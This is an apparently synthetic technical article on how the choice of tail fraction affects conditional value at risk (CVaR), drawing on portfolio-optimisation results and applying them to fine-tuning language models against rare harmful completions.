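# How the choice of tail level affects CVaR training against rare harmful outputs of language models

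## What CVaR measures and how fine-tuning uses it

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of a decision's worst possible outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent of a portfolio's possible losses. The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) showed in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* how to build portfolios that keep it low. Machine-learning researchers now also use it to train language models, because a very harmful output can be so rare that it barely changes an ordinary average.

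Using CVaR requires deciding what share of outcomes counts as the worst, and this choice can matter a great deal. Nakagawa, Noma and Abe (2020) found in *RM-CVaR* that small changes in the share could change the makeup of a whole investment portfolio. Researchers who fine-tune a language model to avoid rare harmful outputs face the same choice. One possible remedy is to combine several shares, but researchers then have to choose how much weight to give each one.

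### Definitions and conventions

Let L be a loss, such as the harm score of a completion (the text a language model writes in response to a prompt), where higher scores mean worse text. The tail fraction α is the share of outcomes that counts as the worst. Value at risk (VaR) is the threshold where that share begins, defined as the smallest number that L exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR is the average of L within the worst α share.

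VaR marks where the tail starts but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are. If the single worst loss grows from 100 to 100,000, the VaR at 5 per cent can stay the same while the CVaR rises. VaR is also awkward for investors because the VaR of two portfolios held together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that this cannot happen with expected shortfall, and that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity.

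Finance papers usually state the confidence level β, which is the share of outcomes outside the tail, so β = 1 − α. The common values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to tail fractions of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Machine-learning papers mostly state α directly, but they tend to score outcomes by reward, where low is bad, so they average the lower tail. Setting L equal to minus the reward converts between the two forms. Papers also use the letters inconsistently. For example, *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (Deo and Murthy, 2023) uses β for the tail fraction.

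### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR is awkward to minimise straight from its definition. One must know the VaR before one knows which outcomes to average, and the VaR moves every time the decision changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed the difficulty with a formula that needs no VaR to begin with:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\left\{\,t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

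Here t is a trial threshold. Raising t slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also reduces the average excess over t, which lowers the second term at a rate equal to the probability that L exceeds t, divided by α. The two effects cancel when that probability equals α. This happens when t is the VaR, so minimising over t finds the VaR without a separate calculation.

An optimiser can now search over the decision and t together. If the loss is a convex function of the decision (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the allowed decisions form a convex set, the joint problem is convex, so any local minimum is global. Replacing the expectation with an average over sampled scenarios turns the portfolio problem into a linear programme with one extra variable per scenario, which standard software solves quickly.

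### Two models whose ranking depends on the level

Suppose two language models each write 1,000 completions. Model A's harm scores are 0 for 990 completions, 10 for nine, and 100 for one. Model B's are 4 for 100 completions and 0 for the rest. At a tail fraction of 0.01, CVaR is the average harm score of the ten worst completions, which is (100 + 9 × 10)/10 = 19 for A and 4 for B.

| Tail fraction α | Confidence level β | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Less harmful model |
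|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.9 | 4 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 4 | A |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.75 | 4 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 19 | 4 | B |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 100 | 4 | B |

The ranking of A and B reverses at a tail fraction of 0.0475, just below the conventional 5 per cent. Which is better depends on whether one cares more about the total amount of harm, which favours A, or about a single terrible completion, which favours B.

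Tied scores like these make CVaR easy to miscalculate. At a tail fraction of 0.005, the worst share of A's output is five completions, one scoring 100 and four scoring 10, so the CVaR is their average, 28. The VaR is 10. Averaging every completion that scores 10 or more would include all ten harmful completions and wrongly give 19. Acerbi and Tasche avoid this error by counting only enough of the tied group at the threshold to bring the total weight to α. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula needs no adjustment for ties, and at t = 10 it gives 10 + 0.09/0.005 = 28.

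### Fine-tuning from human feedback

A language model assigns a probability to every possible completion of a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy and write the probability of completion y given prompt x as π(y | x). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already follow instructions and makes the completions that people prefer more probable.

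People cannot rate every completion during training, so a reward model does it instead. Annotators compare pairs of completions, and developers fit the reward model r(x, y) to these comparisons. In the standard version, the odds that an annotator prefers one completion to another depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The policy then writes completions for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the policy to increase the scores.

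Left alone, this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement and the policy can drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and λ sets its weight. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used such a penalty at every token, or word fragment, for this reason. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and that many developers omit the penalty when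 they train models to reason.

The optimiser itself is usually some form of policy gradient. Write R for the reward of a completion after the penalty. The direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where b is a baseline, for instance the average reward of other completions to the same prompt. In practice the computer samples a batch of completions, scores them, and makes those above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the completion leaves the expected direction unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

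### From the average to the tail

RLHF maximises an average, so gains on some completions can offset losses on others. Improving 999 completions by 0.11 points each outweighs making one completion 100 points worse. Despite its score of 100, model A has less than half of model B's average harm. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) points out that limiting average harm does not solve this problem, since good scores can still offset bad ones under the limit. Methods that learn from comparisons between completions have the same weakness when they optimise an average win rate. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), they cannot distinguish between two policies with equal win rates, even if only one of them occasionally produces something catastrophic.

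Replacing the average with CVaR removes the trade-off, but the linear programme from finance does not carry over. An investor's choice of portfolio generally leaves asset prices alone, so the scenarios stay fixed while the optimiser works. Changing a language model's parameters changes which completions it writes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a gradient for this situation. For harm scores L₁ to L_N in a batch of N completions, it is

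$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,L_i\ge\hat v}(L_i-\hat v)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where v̂ is the VaR estimated from the batch: sort the scores from worst to best and take the one in position αN, rounded up. The optimiser moves against this gradient, so each completion in the tail becomes less likely in proportion to its excess over v̂. The rest of the batch contributes nothing except to help locate v̂.

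Subtracting v̂ is required, unlike subtracting a baseline in the ordinary policy gradient, because the threshold shifts as the policy changes and the subtraction accounts for that shift. Tamar and colleagues showed that without it, an ordinary policy gradient applied to the worst samples does not converge to the right answer however large the batch, and they constructed a case where the error is arbitrarily large.

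The two example models, with each set of 1,000 completions treated as one batch, show how the tail level changes which completions contribute to the gradient and how much weight they get. For model A at α = 0.10, v̂ is 0 and all ten harmful completions contribute, nine with weight 10 and one with weight 100. At α = 0.01, v̂ is 10, so the nine moderately harmful completions have zero weight and the worst one has weight 90. At α = 0.001, the tail holds only the worst completion, which sets v̂, so its weight and the gradient are both zero.

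Model B gives a zero gradient at all three levels, because every completion in its tail scores exactly 4. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe this failure for any return distribution with a flat tail. It matters in practice wherever a grader gives only a few discrete scores. Training at α = 0.20 would restore the gradient for B, since v̂ would then fall to 0. A more general complaint is that the method never learns directly from good completions, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". A theorem in that paper shows that when a share of outcomes larger than α ties for worst, the chance that training escapes the zero gradient falls exponentially as the gap between that share and α grows.

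The worst share of completions can be taken across many prompts or within each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues rank completions across a batch of different prompts, so the tail consists mostly of responses to the prompts that most readily provoke toxic text. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define CVaR separately for each prompt, over the policy's possible completions, and then average over prompts. The same α = 0.05 can therefore mean the worst 5% of everything the model writes or the worst 5% of its answers to each prompt, including harmless prompts.

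### Three kinds of sensitivity to the tail level

People who call CVaR "sensitive to the tail level" may have any of three effects in mind.

Changing the tail level can change which decision is best. Acerbi and Tasche proved that, for a fixed distribution, CVaR varies continuously with the tail fraction α and never falls as α shrinks. Even so, a small change in α can reverse a ranking. When α drops from 0.05 to 0.04, model A's CVaR rises from 3.8 to 4.75, which is enough to make B the better choice. Whether such reversals happen depends on the shape of the losses. If every portfolio's loss follows a normal distribution and the required return is binding, a result of Rockafellar and Uryasev implies that one portfolio minimises CVaR at every confidence level from 0.5 upwards, because CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The level starts to matter when one option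 has rare but very large losses and another has more frequent but smaller ones, as with A and B. Averaging each model's CVaRs at 10 per cent and 1 per cent doesn't avoid the problem, because the ranking then depends on the weights. B wins unless the 10 per cent level gets about 88 per cent of the weight or more.

Sampling noise would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the right α. Only about αN of N samples fall in the tail, and Deo and Murthy note that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If model A's true probability of a score of 100 is one in 1,000, about 37 per cent of batches of 1,000 completions will contain no such score. In those batches, the estimated CVaR drops from 1.9 to 0.9 at a tail fraction of 0.10, and from 100 to 10 at 0.001. A training run at the stricter level can therefore swing from one batch to the next even though the model's real behaviour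 hasn't changed.

The last effect is a mismatch between the tail level used to train a model and the one used to evaluate it. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of a small language model at different tail fractions and scored each copy at several others, using a safety reward where higher is better. On the worst 20 per cent of completions, the copy trained at α = 0.1 scored 8.48 and the copy trained at α = 0.9 scored 5.57. On the worst 80 per cent, the same two copies scored 9.14 and 8.74. A developer who saw only the second evaluation could easily conclude that the training level hardly mattered.

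## Mathematical results on sampling error at a single tail level

### How many samples reach the tail

Only about αN of N samples fall in the tail. For a batch of 128 completions at α = 0.01, that is 1.28 completions, so one or two have to represent the worst 1 per cent of everything the model might write. About 28 per cent of such batches contain no completion from the model's true worst 1 per cent.

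The policy gradient for CVaR uses even less data. It subtracts the VaR, which here is the second-worst score, so only the worst completion gets any weight. At α = 0.05, six completions would get weight if no scores tie. Investors also run short of data. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011) point out in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* that a year of 250 daily returns leaves 12.5 observations for CVaR at 95 per cent confidence.

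Averages over so few samples are noisy. El Karoui and colleagues approximate the variance of the CVaR estimate with the first expression below, where v is the VaR. The second expression rewrites it using m and s, the mean and standard deviation of the excess L − v within the tail:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\max(L-v,0)]}{\alpha^2N}=\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)m^2}{\alpha N}$$

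Only a share α of outcomes have a nonzero excess, which cancels one of the two factors of α. If the excesses are about the same size at every level, making α ten times smaller makes the variance roughly ten times larger. For normally distributed losses, the variance grows somewhat more slowly because the excesses get smaller further out in the tail.

The variance of the CVaR estimate grows faster as α shrinks when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss above x falls roughly as x^(−1/ξ). A larger ξ means a heavier tail. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) uses a formula in which VaR then grows as α^(−ξ). The typical excess over VaR grows at the same rate, so the variance grows as 1/(Nα^(1+2ξ)). With ξ = 1/4, moving from α = 0.10 to 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 32. Once ξ reaches 1/2, the losses have infinite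 variance and the usual confidence intervals no longer apply. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) therefore requires ξ to be below 1/2.

Harm scores usually have a maximum, so their variance is finite, but a few scores far above the rest cause similar problems. In a batch of 1,000 completions from model A in the previous section, one extra score of 100 raises the estimated CVaR by about 2 points at α = 0.05 and by 18 points at α = 0.005. As α falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the standard error of the estimate rises from about 2 to about 18, while the CVaR rises from 3.8 to 28.

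### Why optimising makes the error worse

The CVaR estimate for a single portfolio may be too high or too low. An optimiser compares many portfolios and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, which favours portfolios whose estimates are too low by chance. Suppose 100 portfolios all have a true CVaR of 5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average.

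Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, measured this effect in simulations. They generated 50 months of normally distributed returns on five stock indices. For a fixed expected return, they found the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR at 99 per cent confidence, then computed its true CVaR. The worst 1 per cent of 50 months is half a month, so each portfolio's estimated CVaR was its loss in its worst month.

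Over 50 repetitions, the estimated CVaR of the optimised portfolios ranged from 1.7 to 5.9 per cent of the investment per month. Their true CVaR ranged from 6.2 to 9.4 per cent, so every estimate was too low. For portfolios picked at random, the estimates were only slightly too low, which suggests that most of the gap came from optimising.

Minimising variance on the same data gave portfolios with a true CVaR of 6.1 to 6.9 per cent. In other words, an investor who cared only about the tail would have done better to ignore it and use all the data. The contrast was sharper when Lim and colleagues added a 5 per cent monthly chance of a crash with exponentially distributed losses. True CVaR was then 27 to 106 per cent for the portfolios that minimised estimated CVaR, and 27 to 30 per cent for those that minimised variance. (Losses above 100 per cent are possible because the simulated investors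 could sell assets they had borrowed.)

With enough data, however, minimising CVaR directly can produce a lower true CVaR than minimising variance. In a third market, where crash losses followed a power law, the optimiser no longer had a return target and received 200 months of data. The true CVaR of the minimum-variance portfolios reached 17.6 per cent, against 14.0 per cent for the minimum-CVaR portfolios.

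### When no best portfolio exists

With too little data, estimated CVaR may have no minimum. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, explain why using an example with two assets and two periods. Say asset A returned 3 per cent and then −1 per cent, while asset B returned 1 per cent and then −2 per cent. An investor who borrows B, sells it and buys A with the proceeds gains 2 cents per dollar in the first period and 1 cent in the second. Doubling the position doubles both gains, so the estimated risk falls without limit as the position grows, even though A may have beaten B only by chance.

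They proved that an optimum can also fail to exist under any coherent risk measure. Coherent measures satisfy four axioms, including the rule on combined portfolios that VaR violates. CVaR is coherent, and so is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Combining levels therefore can't guarantee that an optimum exists.

In the extreme case where only the single worst period counts, the chance that N assets and T observations yield an optimum is exactly the chance of at least N − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This holds for normal returns and for the wider family of elliptical distributions. For ten assets, the chance is 21 per cent with 15 observations, 68 per cent with 20 and 99 per cent with 30. As N and T grow together, the chance comes to drop abruptly from near 1 to near 0 as N/T rises past 1/2.

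Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard calculated this critical ratio for other confidence levels in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*. They used the replica method, which physicists use to average over random materials, to average over random return histories. Nobody has rigorously justified one step of the method for this problem, but simulations agree with its results. For confidence levels of 0.90 and above, the critical ratio is very close to 1/2, so an investor needs at least two observations per asset, compared with one when minimising variance.

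Less strict levels lower the critical ratio, so they require more data for an optimum to exist, even though a wider tail uses more of the sample. This happens because a wider tail also includes more of the gains, so a combination of assets can more easily appear riskless by chance. At α = 1, where CVaR is the plain average loss, some combination always appears to offer unlimited gains.

The chosen portfolio gets worse well before the optimum disappears. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, derived a simple formula for investors who first fit a normal distribution to the returns. Let r be N/T and r_c its critical value. The true CVaR of the chosen portfolio, divided by the lowest achievable CVaR, is about

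$$\sqrt{\frac{r_c}{r_c-r}}$$

At half the critical ratio, the investor bears 41 per cent more risk than necessary, and at 90 per cent of that ratio, more than three times the minimum. Optimising on raw historical returns gives the same inverse-square-root growth as the ratio nears a lower limit. The investor gets no warning from the estimated CVaR, which Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, found falls to zero exactly where the true error becomes infinite.

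They also calculated how many observations per asset an investor needs to keep the excess risk below a chosen percentage when returns are independent and normal:

| Tail fraction α | Confidence level β | Raw data, 10% error | Raw data, 5% error | Fitted normal, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 14 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 17 | 33 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 24 | 47 | 7 |
| 0.025 | 0.975 | 35 | 72 | 7 |
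| 0.02 | 0.98 | 40 | 83 | 7 |

For 100 stocks at 97.5 per cent confidence, limiting the error to 10 per cent requires 3,500 observations, or about 14 years of daily data. Heavier tails would presumably require more. Stricter levels also need more raw data, but in this range the requirement grows more slowly than 1/α. Shrinking the tail fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.02, takes 2.4 times the data. Deo and Murthy's 1/α rule applies as α approaches zero. Relaxing the level helps little beyond a certain point, since tripling the tail from 0.10 to 0.30 only cuts the requirement from 17 observations to 14.

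### Penalties and fitted distributions

One remedy is to penalise extreme positions. *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with $\ell_2$ regularization* (Papp, Caccioli and Kondor, 2016) adds the sum of squared portfolio weights to the objective. Estimated CVaR changes in proportion to the size of a position, while the penalty grows with its square, so for large enough positions the penalty outweighs any estimated reduction in CVaR, and an optimum always exists. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights grows only in proportion to position size, and *$L_p$ regularized portfolio optimization* (2014) shows that it can't remove the instability.

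The squared penalty can cut the amount of data needed for a given error by a factor of about four. A penalty strong enough to cut it further almost entirely determines the answer, pulling the portfolio towards equal weights whatever the returns were. The KL penalty in RLHF similarly pulls a policy towards its starting model. By analogy, a stable result at a very strict tail level could simply mean that the penalty has outweighed the few harmful completions in each batch. Comparing the trained model with its starting model would help show whether this had happened.

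El Karoui and colleagues instead penalised portfolios whose estimated mean or CVaR had a high variance. In simulations, the penalty brought portfolios closer, on average, to the best achievable trade-off between risk and return. They also proposed minimising variance whenever returns follow an elliptical distribution, because CVaR then depends only on the mean and standard deviation. Every observation helps to estimate those two numbers, which is why the values in the table's fitted-normal column are much lower. The requirement falls slightly at stricter levels because CVaR there depends more on the standard deviation and less on the mean, which is harder to estimate.

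The drawback of assuming an elliptical distribution is that it ties the far tail to the rest of the data, which removes the sensitivity that makes the choice of level difficult. This would be a poor assumption for a language model whose ordinary completions reveal little about its worst ones. Fitting a normal distribution raises the feasibility limit but does not eliminate it. At 99 per cent confidence, the critical ratio rises from about 0.5 to 0.877, according to Varga-Haszonits and Kondor.

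Troop and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They fit a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to losses above a threshold lower than the VaR, then extrapolate to the stricter level. A lower threshold brings in more data but can bias the estimate if the curve fits badly there, so they derive a correction for the bias. Their method estimates the CVaR of a given distribution, and an optimiser could still exploit the estimate's remaining errors.

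### Sampling error in policy gradients

Fine-tuning has its own version of the variance calculation. Liu and colleagues train a small network to predict the VaR for each prompt and tail level, so they don't need to read it off each batch. The network adjusts its threshold by comparing the share of completions that fall on the bad side of it with α. For B prompts with N completions each, the mean squared error of the threshold's gradient is at most

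$$\frac{\ell^2}{4BN\alpha^2}+\frac{\ell^2}{B\alpha^2}$$

where ℓ is a cap on the size of the network's own gradient and α is the strictest level used in training. The first term comes from sampling completions and the second from sampling prompts. Their bound for the policy's gradient also grows as 1/α² when α is small.

That is much faster than the 1/α growth of the variance of a tail average, and the proof shows why. Let P be the probability that a completion falls on the bad side of the threshold. The sampling variance for one prompt is then proportional to

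$$\frac{P(1-P)}{\alpha^2N}$$

Liu and colleagues replace P(1 − P) with 1/4, its maximum, which occurs at P = 1/2. When the threshold is placed correctly, P = α and the expression becomes (1 − α)/(αN). At α = 0.01, this equals 99/N, compared with 2,500/N in the worst case. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.01 multiplies the worst-case value by 100 and the correct-threshold value by 11.

The second term of the bound is also pessimistic. If the threshold is right for every prompt, exactly a share α of each prompt's completions falls on the bad side, so the variation between prompts disappears from the threshold's gradient. The policy's gradient again has sampling variance of order 1/α, because a tail completion gets a weight of order 1/α, whose square is of order 1/α², but only a share α of completions carry that weight.

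The 1/α² bound therefore describes training that has gone badly wrong, for example because the threshold network is still untrained or the policy has changed faster than the network can adjust. A developer who tightens α from 0.10 to 0.01 can expect to need roughly ten times as many completions for equally precise gradients, or more if the scores are heavy-tailed. A hundredfold increase would guarantee the same precision even in the worst case.

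### Where portfolios and language models differ

CVaR training draws new completions from the current policy at every step, whereas an investor can't rerun the past five years to see whether an asset's good record was luck. A harmful completion missing from one batch may appear in the next, so much of the sampling error averages out if the updates are small enough. The critical ratio of assets to observations has no direct equivalent in language model training, and the portfolio results don't imply that a model needs two completions per parameter.

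Probabilities also can't go below zero or above one, so a policy can't take the unlimited positions that leave a portfolio problem without an optimum. A policy is more like an investor who isn't allowed to sell borrowed assets. That investor's problem always has a solution, but Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that the solution jumps from one extreme allowed portfolio to another as the sample changes. A policy optimised for too long against one fixed batch could behave similarly.

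The language model's problem is harder in other respects. It is not convex, and Liu and colleagues prove only that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no further improvement. A much better policy may exist elsewhere. If training at α = 0.01 gives a worse model than training at α = 0.10, the cause may be noisy gradients, which more samples would reduce, or a poor stationary point, which more samples may not fix.

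The tail also moves during training. Completions from an earlier batch come from an older version of the model, so reusing them requires reweighting, as in importance sampling. A threshold estimated a few hundred updates ago may no longer be accurate, and an inaccurate threshold pushes the gradient error back towards the worst-case bound.

Sampling new completions doesn't correct errors in the reward model. If it scores some kind of harmful text as harmless, it will do so in every batch, and the optimiser can exploit the mistake much as a portfolio optimiser exploits lucky past returns. Selection error can also return at the end of training, when developers score many saved versions of a model on the same prompts and completions and keep the one with the lowest CVaR. That version's estimated CVaR will tend to be too low, so developers need to test it again on completions they didn't use to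 choose it.

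## Mathematical results on combining tail levels

Training at one strict tail level gives noisy estimates, while a looser level puts less weight on the very worst completions. Combining several levels might offer a compromise. A developer can minimise a weighted average of the CVaRs at different levels, or draw one level at random for each training step. A developer can also find the best CVaR attainable at each level separately, then minimise the largest gap between the model's CVaRs and those best values.

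### The weight profile of an average

Take tail fractions α₁ to α_K and give them non-negative weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1. The combined objective is

$$M(L)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_k}(L)$$

CVaR at level α gives every outcome in the worst α share a weight of 1/α, compared with 1 in a plain average. M is therefore a weighted average of outcomes too. Rank the outcomes from worst to best and let p run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The weight at position p is

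$$\varphi(p)=\sum_{k:\,\alpha_k\ge p}\frac{w_k}{\alpha_k}$$

This weight profile is flat except for a step down at each tail fraction. Because worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones, M is a spectral risk measure, a class introduced in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001). Conversely, every non-negative profile with total weight 1 that never rises as outcomes improve corresponds to some weighted average of CVaRs, possibly over a continuous range of levels. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) gives a formula that recovers the weight on a level by multiplying α by the size of the step there.

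Acerbi also proved that no other profile gives a coherent measure. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single position and none on the losses beyond it.

A more general result, Kusuoka's representation, covers every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses. Each such measure is the largest weighted average of CVaRs over some set of possible weights (Li, Tong and Xu, 2022, *Randomization of Spectral Risk Measure and Distributional Robustness*). A spectral measure is the case where the set has one member. If a developer has no idea how to weight five levels and guards against the worst of all possible weightings, the result is the same as using only the strictest level, because CVaR never falls as α shrinks.

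Minimising the average takes only a modest extension of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Acerbi and Simonetti (2018), in *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk*, point out that CVaR needs just one threshold because it only has to separate the tail from everything else. A staircase with K steps below p = 1 needs K thresholds:

$$M(L)=\min_{t_1,\dots,t_K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\left\{t_k+\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t_k,0)\big]\right\}$$

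The portfolio problem is still a linear programme when it combines several CVaR levels. With 512 scenarios, five levels need 2,560 extra scenario variables, compared with 512 for one level. A profile that gives each of N samples a different weight needs N − 1 thresholds.

In fine-tuning, the gradient of M is the weighted average of the single-level gradients. Completion i gets the weight

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{w_k}{\alpha_kN}\max(L_i-\hat v_k,\,0)$$

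where v̂_k is the VaR estimated at level α_k. This can rescue a level that gives no gradient by itself. Averaging α = 0.001 with α = 0.10 would give model A from the earlier example a usable gradient, but model B's would stay at zero. Combining levels helps with ties only if at least one level reaches past the tied group.

### Five levels with equal weights

Suppose a developer averages the CVaRs at tail fractions of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, each with weight 0.2. The CVaR at 0.01 adds 0.2/0.01 = 20 to the weight on the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, and the others add 10, 6.7, 5 and 4, for a total of 45.7. The next 1 per cent gets all of these contributions except the one from 0.01, and each further 1 per cent loses the contribution from the next tail fraction.

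| Outcomes, worst first | α = 0.01 alone | α = 0.03 alone | α = 0.05 alone | Average of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 100 | 33.3 | 20 | 45.7 |
| 1–2% | 0 | 33.3 | 20 | 25.7 |
| 2–3% | 0 | 33.3 | 20 | 15.7 |
| 3–4% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| 4–5% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective sample size from 512 completions | 5.1 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 16.6 |

The last row gives the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. It equals N divided by the average of φ(p)², which is αN for a single level α. By this measure, the five-level average is less noisy than its strictest level alone, noisier than its loosest, and about as noisy as a single level of 0.032.

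Effective sample size is only a rough guide here, because it treats the weights as fixed in advance. In fact a completion's weight depends on its rank, and scores usually vary more towards the far end of the tail, where the weights are largest. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, needed a more exact calculation for a method that filters a language model's outputs to limit human-rated harm. They showed that, in large samples, the error of any such weighted average is approximately normal. With S(r) as the probability that L exceeds r, its variance is about

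$$\frac{1}{N}\iint\varphi(S(r))\,\varphi(S(s))\big[\min(S(r),S(s))-S(r)S(s)\big]\,dr\,ds$$

For exponentially distributed losses with a mean of 1, 512 samples give a standard error of 0.62 at α = 0.01 and 0.28 at α = 0.05. The five-level average has a standard error of 0.39, about the same as a single level of α = 0.025. If the tail is heavier, with ξ = 1/4, the matching level is about 0.023. The average is therefore about as noisy as a single level between 0.02 and 0.03, and slightly noisier than its effective sample size suggests.

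Averaging reduces noise so little because the five CVaR estimates come from the same few completions. In the exponential example, the errors at α = 0.01 and α = 0.05 have a correlation of 0.81. If the five estimates were independent, their average would have less than a quarter of the variance.

A guarantee that covers less favourable distributions requires more data. Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures*, bounded the probability that an estimate misses the true value by more than a chosen amount. The exponent of their bound contains N divided by the square of the largest weight in the profile. Moving from α = 0.05 alone, with a largest weight of 20, to the five-level average would therefore take about 5.2 times as many samples to keep the exponent the same. In the exponential example, the variance only doubles. Their theorem assumes a smooth profile,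 so a developer would first have to smooth the staircase.

### Drawing the level at random

Li and colleagues describe a decision maker whose attitude to risk changes with circumstances, using confidence levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They show that averaging over these random choices gives a fixed spectral measure. Here, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes gets a weight of 2 + 6 + 50 = 58.

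The same reasoning applies to a training run that draws level α_k with probability w_k at each step, provided the policy does not receive the level as an input. The expected gradient is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_k}$$

which is exactly the gradient of the weighted average. Random drawing therefore gives the developer no new objective. The equality can fail in practice if the optimiser clips or rescales each gradient, since that may shrink the large gradients from strict levels more than the others.

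Drawing a level at random for each step also adds noise, because successive steps optimize for different levels. In the exponential example, estimating the objective from one randomly drawn level gives 3.3 times the variance of using all five levels on the same 512 losses. Once the batch is sorted, reading off five thresholds takes almost no more computation than reading off one. For a policy that isn't given the level, computing the average over levels directly seems better.

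If the policy receives the tail level, it no longer has to find one compromise for all levels. Liu and colleagues draw a tail fraction for each prompt and give it to the policy along with the prompt. Their objective is still an average over levels, but the policy can respond differently at each one. In the example, model A has an average CVaR of 8.68 over the five levels, and model B has an average of 4. A policy that could imitate A when it received α = 0.05, and B at the stricter levels, would have an average CVaR of 3.96.

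Liu and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a policy that comes within ε of the best attainable CVaR at every training level comes within ε + 2Lh at every level in between, where h is the largest spacing between neighbouring training levels and L is a constant. A finer grid makes the 2Lh term smaller. Whoever uses the model still has to choose a level, but can do so after training.

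### Choosing weights instead of a level

Averaging across tail levels doesn't remove the choice either, since the ranking of the two example models depends on which levels the developer includes and how they are weighted. Equal weights on tail fractions from 0.01 to 0.05 favour model B, while equal weights on those from 0.06 to 0.10 favour model A.

Acerbi concluded that financial arguments alone do not single out a natural profile, and that any profile meeting his conditions represents a legitimate attitude to risk. Researchers have used many profiles. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) lists six families, including mean–CVaR, which averages CVaR with the plain mean, and an exponential profile whose weights decline smoothly from the worst outcome to the best.

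Raising a profile's risk-aversion parameter can reduce measured risk. In *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*, Dowd and Cotter (2011) derived profiles from two standard economic models of risk aversion, one using an exponential function and the other a power function. For normally distributed losses with a standard deviation of 1, raising the exponential version's parameter from 5 to 25 increased measured risk from 1.08 to 1.95, as expected. In the power version, raising the parameter from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced measured risk from 0.70 to 0.10, because a larger parameter flattened the profile and moved weight away from the worst losses. The power version still satisfied all of Acerbi's conditions, so a developer who chooses a family of profiles by name should check the weights it produces.

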